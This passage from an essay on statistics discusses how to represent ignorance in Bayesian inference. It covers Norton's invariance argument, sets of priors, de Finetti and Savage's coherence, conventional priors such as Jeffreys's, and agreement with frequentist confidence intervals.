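Both changes reverse the order of the values. The first formula turns 0.2 into 0.8, so invariance requires values below 0.2 to have the same probability as values above 0.8. The square-root formula turns 0.2 into 0.4, so values below 0.2 must also have the same probability as values above 0.4. The range from 0.4 to 0.8 must therefore have probability zero. Repeating the argument from other starting points gives every range a probability of zero, so the total can't be 1.

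Norton keeps the invariance and gives up the assumption that ignorance is a probability distribution, though most people would blame the demand for so much invariance. He imagines a coded message about two possibilities, "land" and "sea", with two code books. Each code number stands for a statement in one book and its negation in the other. If we are completely ignorant, learning which book is in use shouldn't change how strongly we believe the statement a given number stands for. We must then believe "sea" as strongly as "not sea", and "land and sea" as strongly as its negation.

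Norton adds that we must believe a statement at least as strongly as any statement that implies it. "Land and sea" implies "sea", so we believe "sea" at least as strongly as "land and sea". "Not sea" has the same degree of belief as "sea" and implies "not both land and sea", so we believe "not both land and sea" at least as strongly as "sea". But "not both land and sea" has the same degree of belief as "land and sea", so all four degrees are equal. Norton extends the argument to every statement that is neither certainly true nor certainly false.

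Probabilities can't behave like this. Each would have to be 1/2, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. But "sea with land" and "sea without land" are separate ways for "sea" to be true, so the probability of "sea" would have to be 1 as well as 1/2.

Norton acknowledges a drawback of his proposal, that this state of ignorance is not additive and can't be updated by Bayes' rule. Someone who starts in this state can't use a count of three decays to estimate a decay rate, so the proposal describes ignorance but doesn't explain how anyone could learn from data.

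His argument is convincing against the claim that a prior can represent complete ignorance. It is weaker against the 1/λ prior for someone who knows that λ is a decay rate and is ignorant only of its size. That person has a reason to consider changes of unit, but no comparable reason to consider changes like the square-root one.

### Sets of probabilities

A less drastic alternative represents a state of belief by a set of probability distributions. For a coin we know is fair, the set has one member, which gives heads a probability of 1/2. For life near Sirius, the set could include every distribution, so the probability of life would range from 0 to 1. A single prior of 1/2 treats the two cases alike, although we know a lot about the coin and almost nothing about Sirius. The range also stays the same however we divide "no life", so the conflict between 1/2 and 1/3 disappears. *An Argument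 for the Principle of Indifference*, from 2019, describes such a state as maximally non-committal, but defends indifference instead.

The difficulty is that a person who starts with every possible prior can't learn. Consider the chance θ that an experiment succeeds, and priors equivalent to having already seen a successes and b failures. After 9 successes in 10 trials, the posterior mean is

(9 + a) / (10 + a + b)

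If a and b can be as large as we like, the posterior mean can still take any value between 0 and 1. If we require a + b to equal 2, the data can narrow this range again. The posterior mean then lies between 0.75 and 0.92 after 9 successes in 10 trials, and between 0.88 and 0.90 after 90 successes in 100. But we have to choose the number 2, and a larger number would give wider ranges, so we still have to choose a set of priors instead of a single one.

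A natural set of priors for a decay rate λ contains the power laws from 1/λ to the flat prior. Three decays in a minute give posterior means from 3 to 4 per minute, and 300 decays in a minute give means from 300 to 301. Reporting the whole range shows how much the estimate depends on the prior.

Norton objects that the members of the set are still probability distributions, so they don't have the symmetry he requires. Suppose we exchange every statement about a fair die with its negation. The numbers assigned to "1" and "2" each change from 1/6 to 5/6, while the number assigned to "1 or 2" changes from 2/6 to 4/6. Because 4/6 is not the sum of 5/6 and 5/6, the new numbers are not a probability distribution. A defender of sets can reply that the range of probabilities across the set, rather than any single member, represents our ignorance, and that this range runs from 0 to 1 for both "life"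 and "no life".

Norton also considers the belief functions of Arthur Dempster and Shafer, which can assign zero belief to both a statement and its negation. He objects that zero belief in a statement can mean either ignorance or disbelief, depending on the belief assigned to its negation.

### Coherence without a correct prior

Bruno de Finetti and Savage gave up the search for a correct prior. They required only coherence, which means refusing any combination of bets that is sure to lose money. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if there is life near Sirius, and another 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if there isn't. They pay $1.20 and get back $1 either way. To avoid such losses, their prices must obey the laws of probability. Prices of 10 and 90 cents do, and so do 50 and 50.

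Kass and Wasserman report that Savage also thought it had proved impossible to say precisely what it means to "know nothing". Jeffreys responded, "but who needs a definition?"

Subjectivists can still explain why scientists come to agree. Suppose one person has a flat prior on θ, and a sceptic has a prior proportional to (1 − θ)⁸, with a mean of 0.1. After 9 successes in 10 trials, their posterior means are 0.83 and 0.50. After 900 successes in 1000, they are 0.90 and 0.89. The explanation works less well for small experiments, where an agreed prior would be most useful.

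Coherence also gives a reason to reject some ignorance priors. In the family tree example, someone who trusts the flat prior should be willing to pay 67 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the unknown number is a child of the reported one. This happens only a third of the time, so the buyer loses about 33 cents per ticket on average.

Jaynes wanted something stricter than coherence, but he didn't dismiss expert judgment. He regarded an engineer's opinion of a machine's reliability as good evidence if it rested on calculations of stress and wear, though he insisted that the analysis use the facts behind the opinion instead of the opinion itself. That is good advice when the engineer can state those facts, but when they come from long experience and the engineer can't put them in testable form, Jaynes's method can't use them, while a subjectivist can ask for the engineer's probabilities.

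### Priors as conventions

Savage used the label "necessary" for the view that a body of evidence justifies exactly one opinion, and he counted Jeffreys among its supporters. Kass and Wasserman think this label doesn't account for Jeffreys's later move towards choosing priors by convention. Even then, Jeffreys recommended equal probabilities for a finite list of hypotheses when there was no reason to prefer any of them, but he called this "merely a formal way of expressing ignorance".

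Treating priors as conventions is more modest than Jaynes's position and easier to defend, since examples like wine and water don't refute a convention. Norton welcomes the shift from "ignorance priors" to names such as "priors constructed by some formal rule", because these describe the methods without overstating what they can do.

Jeffreys's comparison with units of measurement has a limit, though. Measuring in feet rather than metres doesn't change whether a table fits through a door, but replacing the 1/λ prior with a flat one raises the decay rate estimated from three decays by a third, which might affect a decision. Readers can replace the conventional prior with another only if the scientist also publishes the likelihood.

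### Agreement with confidence intervals

Choosing one convention over its rivals also requires a reason, and many objective Bayesians look for one in how often the resulting conclusions are correct. The theorem of Welch and Peers supports Jeffreys's general rule on these grounds when there is one unknown and the likelihood is smooth. This defence can appeal even to people who reject prior probabilities, because it treats the prior as a device for producing reliable limits.

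However, agreement with the usual intervals is not always a merit. Jaynes gives the example of someone who knows in advance that θ is at most 6. A conventional analysis that leaves this out could estimate θ as 8, with a 90 per cent interval from 7 to 9. If the errors are normal, a prior that is flat up to 6 and zero above it gives a posterior mean of about 5.84. The interval from 7 to 9 may come from a procedure that is right 90 per cent of the time, but here it must be wrong because θ is at most 6.

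Berger argued in 2004 that statisticians could use formal objective methods with confidence but should be more careful with casual ones. His 2025 talk drew on a collection of 22 counterexamples and described how such examples had shaped the objective Bayesian philosophy. Developing a philosophy this way is more like improving an engineering design after each failure than like deriving the one correct prior from a state of information. Kass and Wasserman had reached a similar conclusion in 1996. They thought it dangerous to trust any default prior when there are few data relative to the number of unknowns, but considered Jeffreys's rules and their variants reasonable when data are plentiful.

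Long-run accuracy gives little guidance about a single yes-or-no question, such as whether there is life near Sirius. Before anyone has looked, there is no experiment we could imagine repeating. If we had records of how many similar stars have life, we could use them to set the prior, but the prior would then come from those records and not from invariance.
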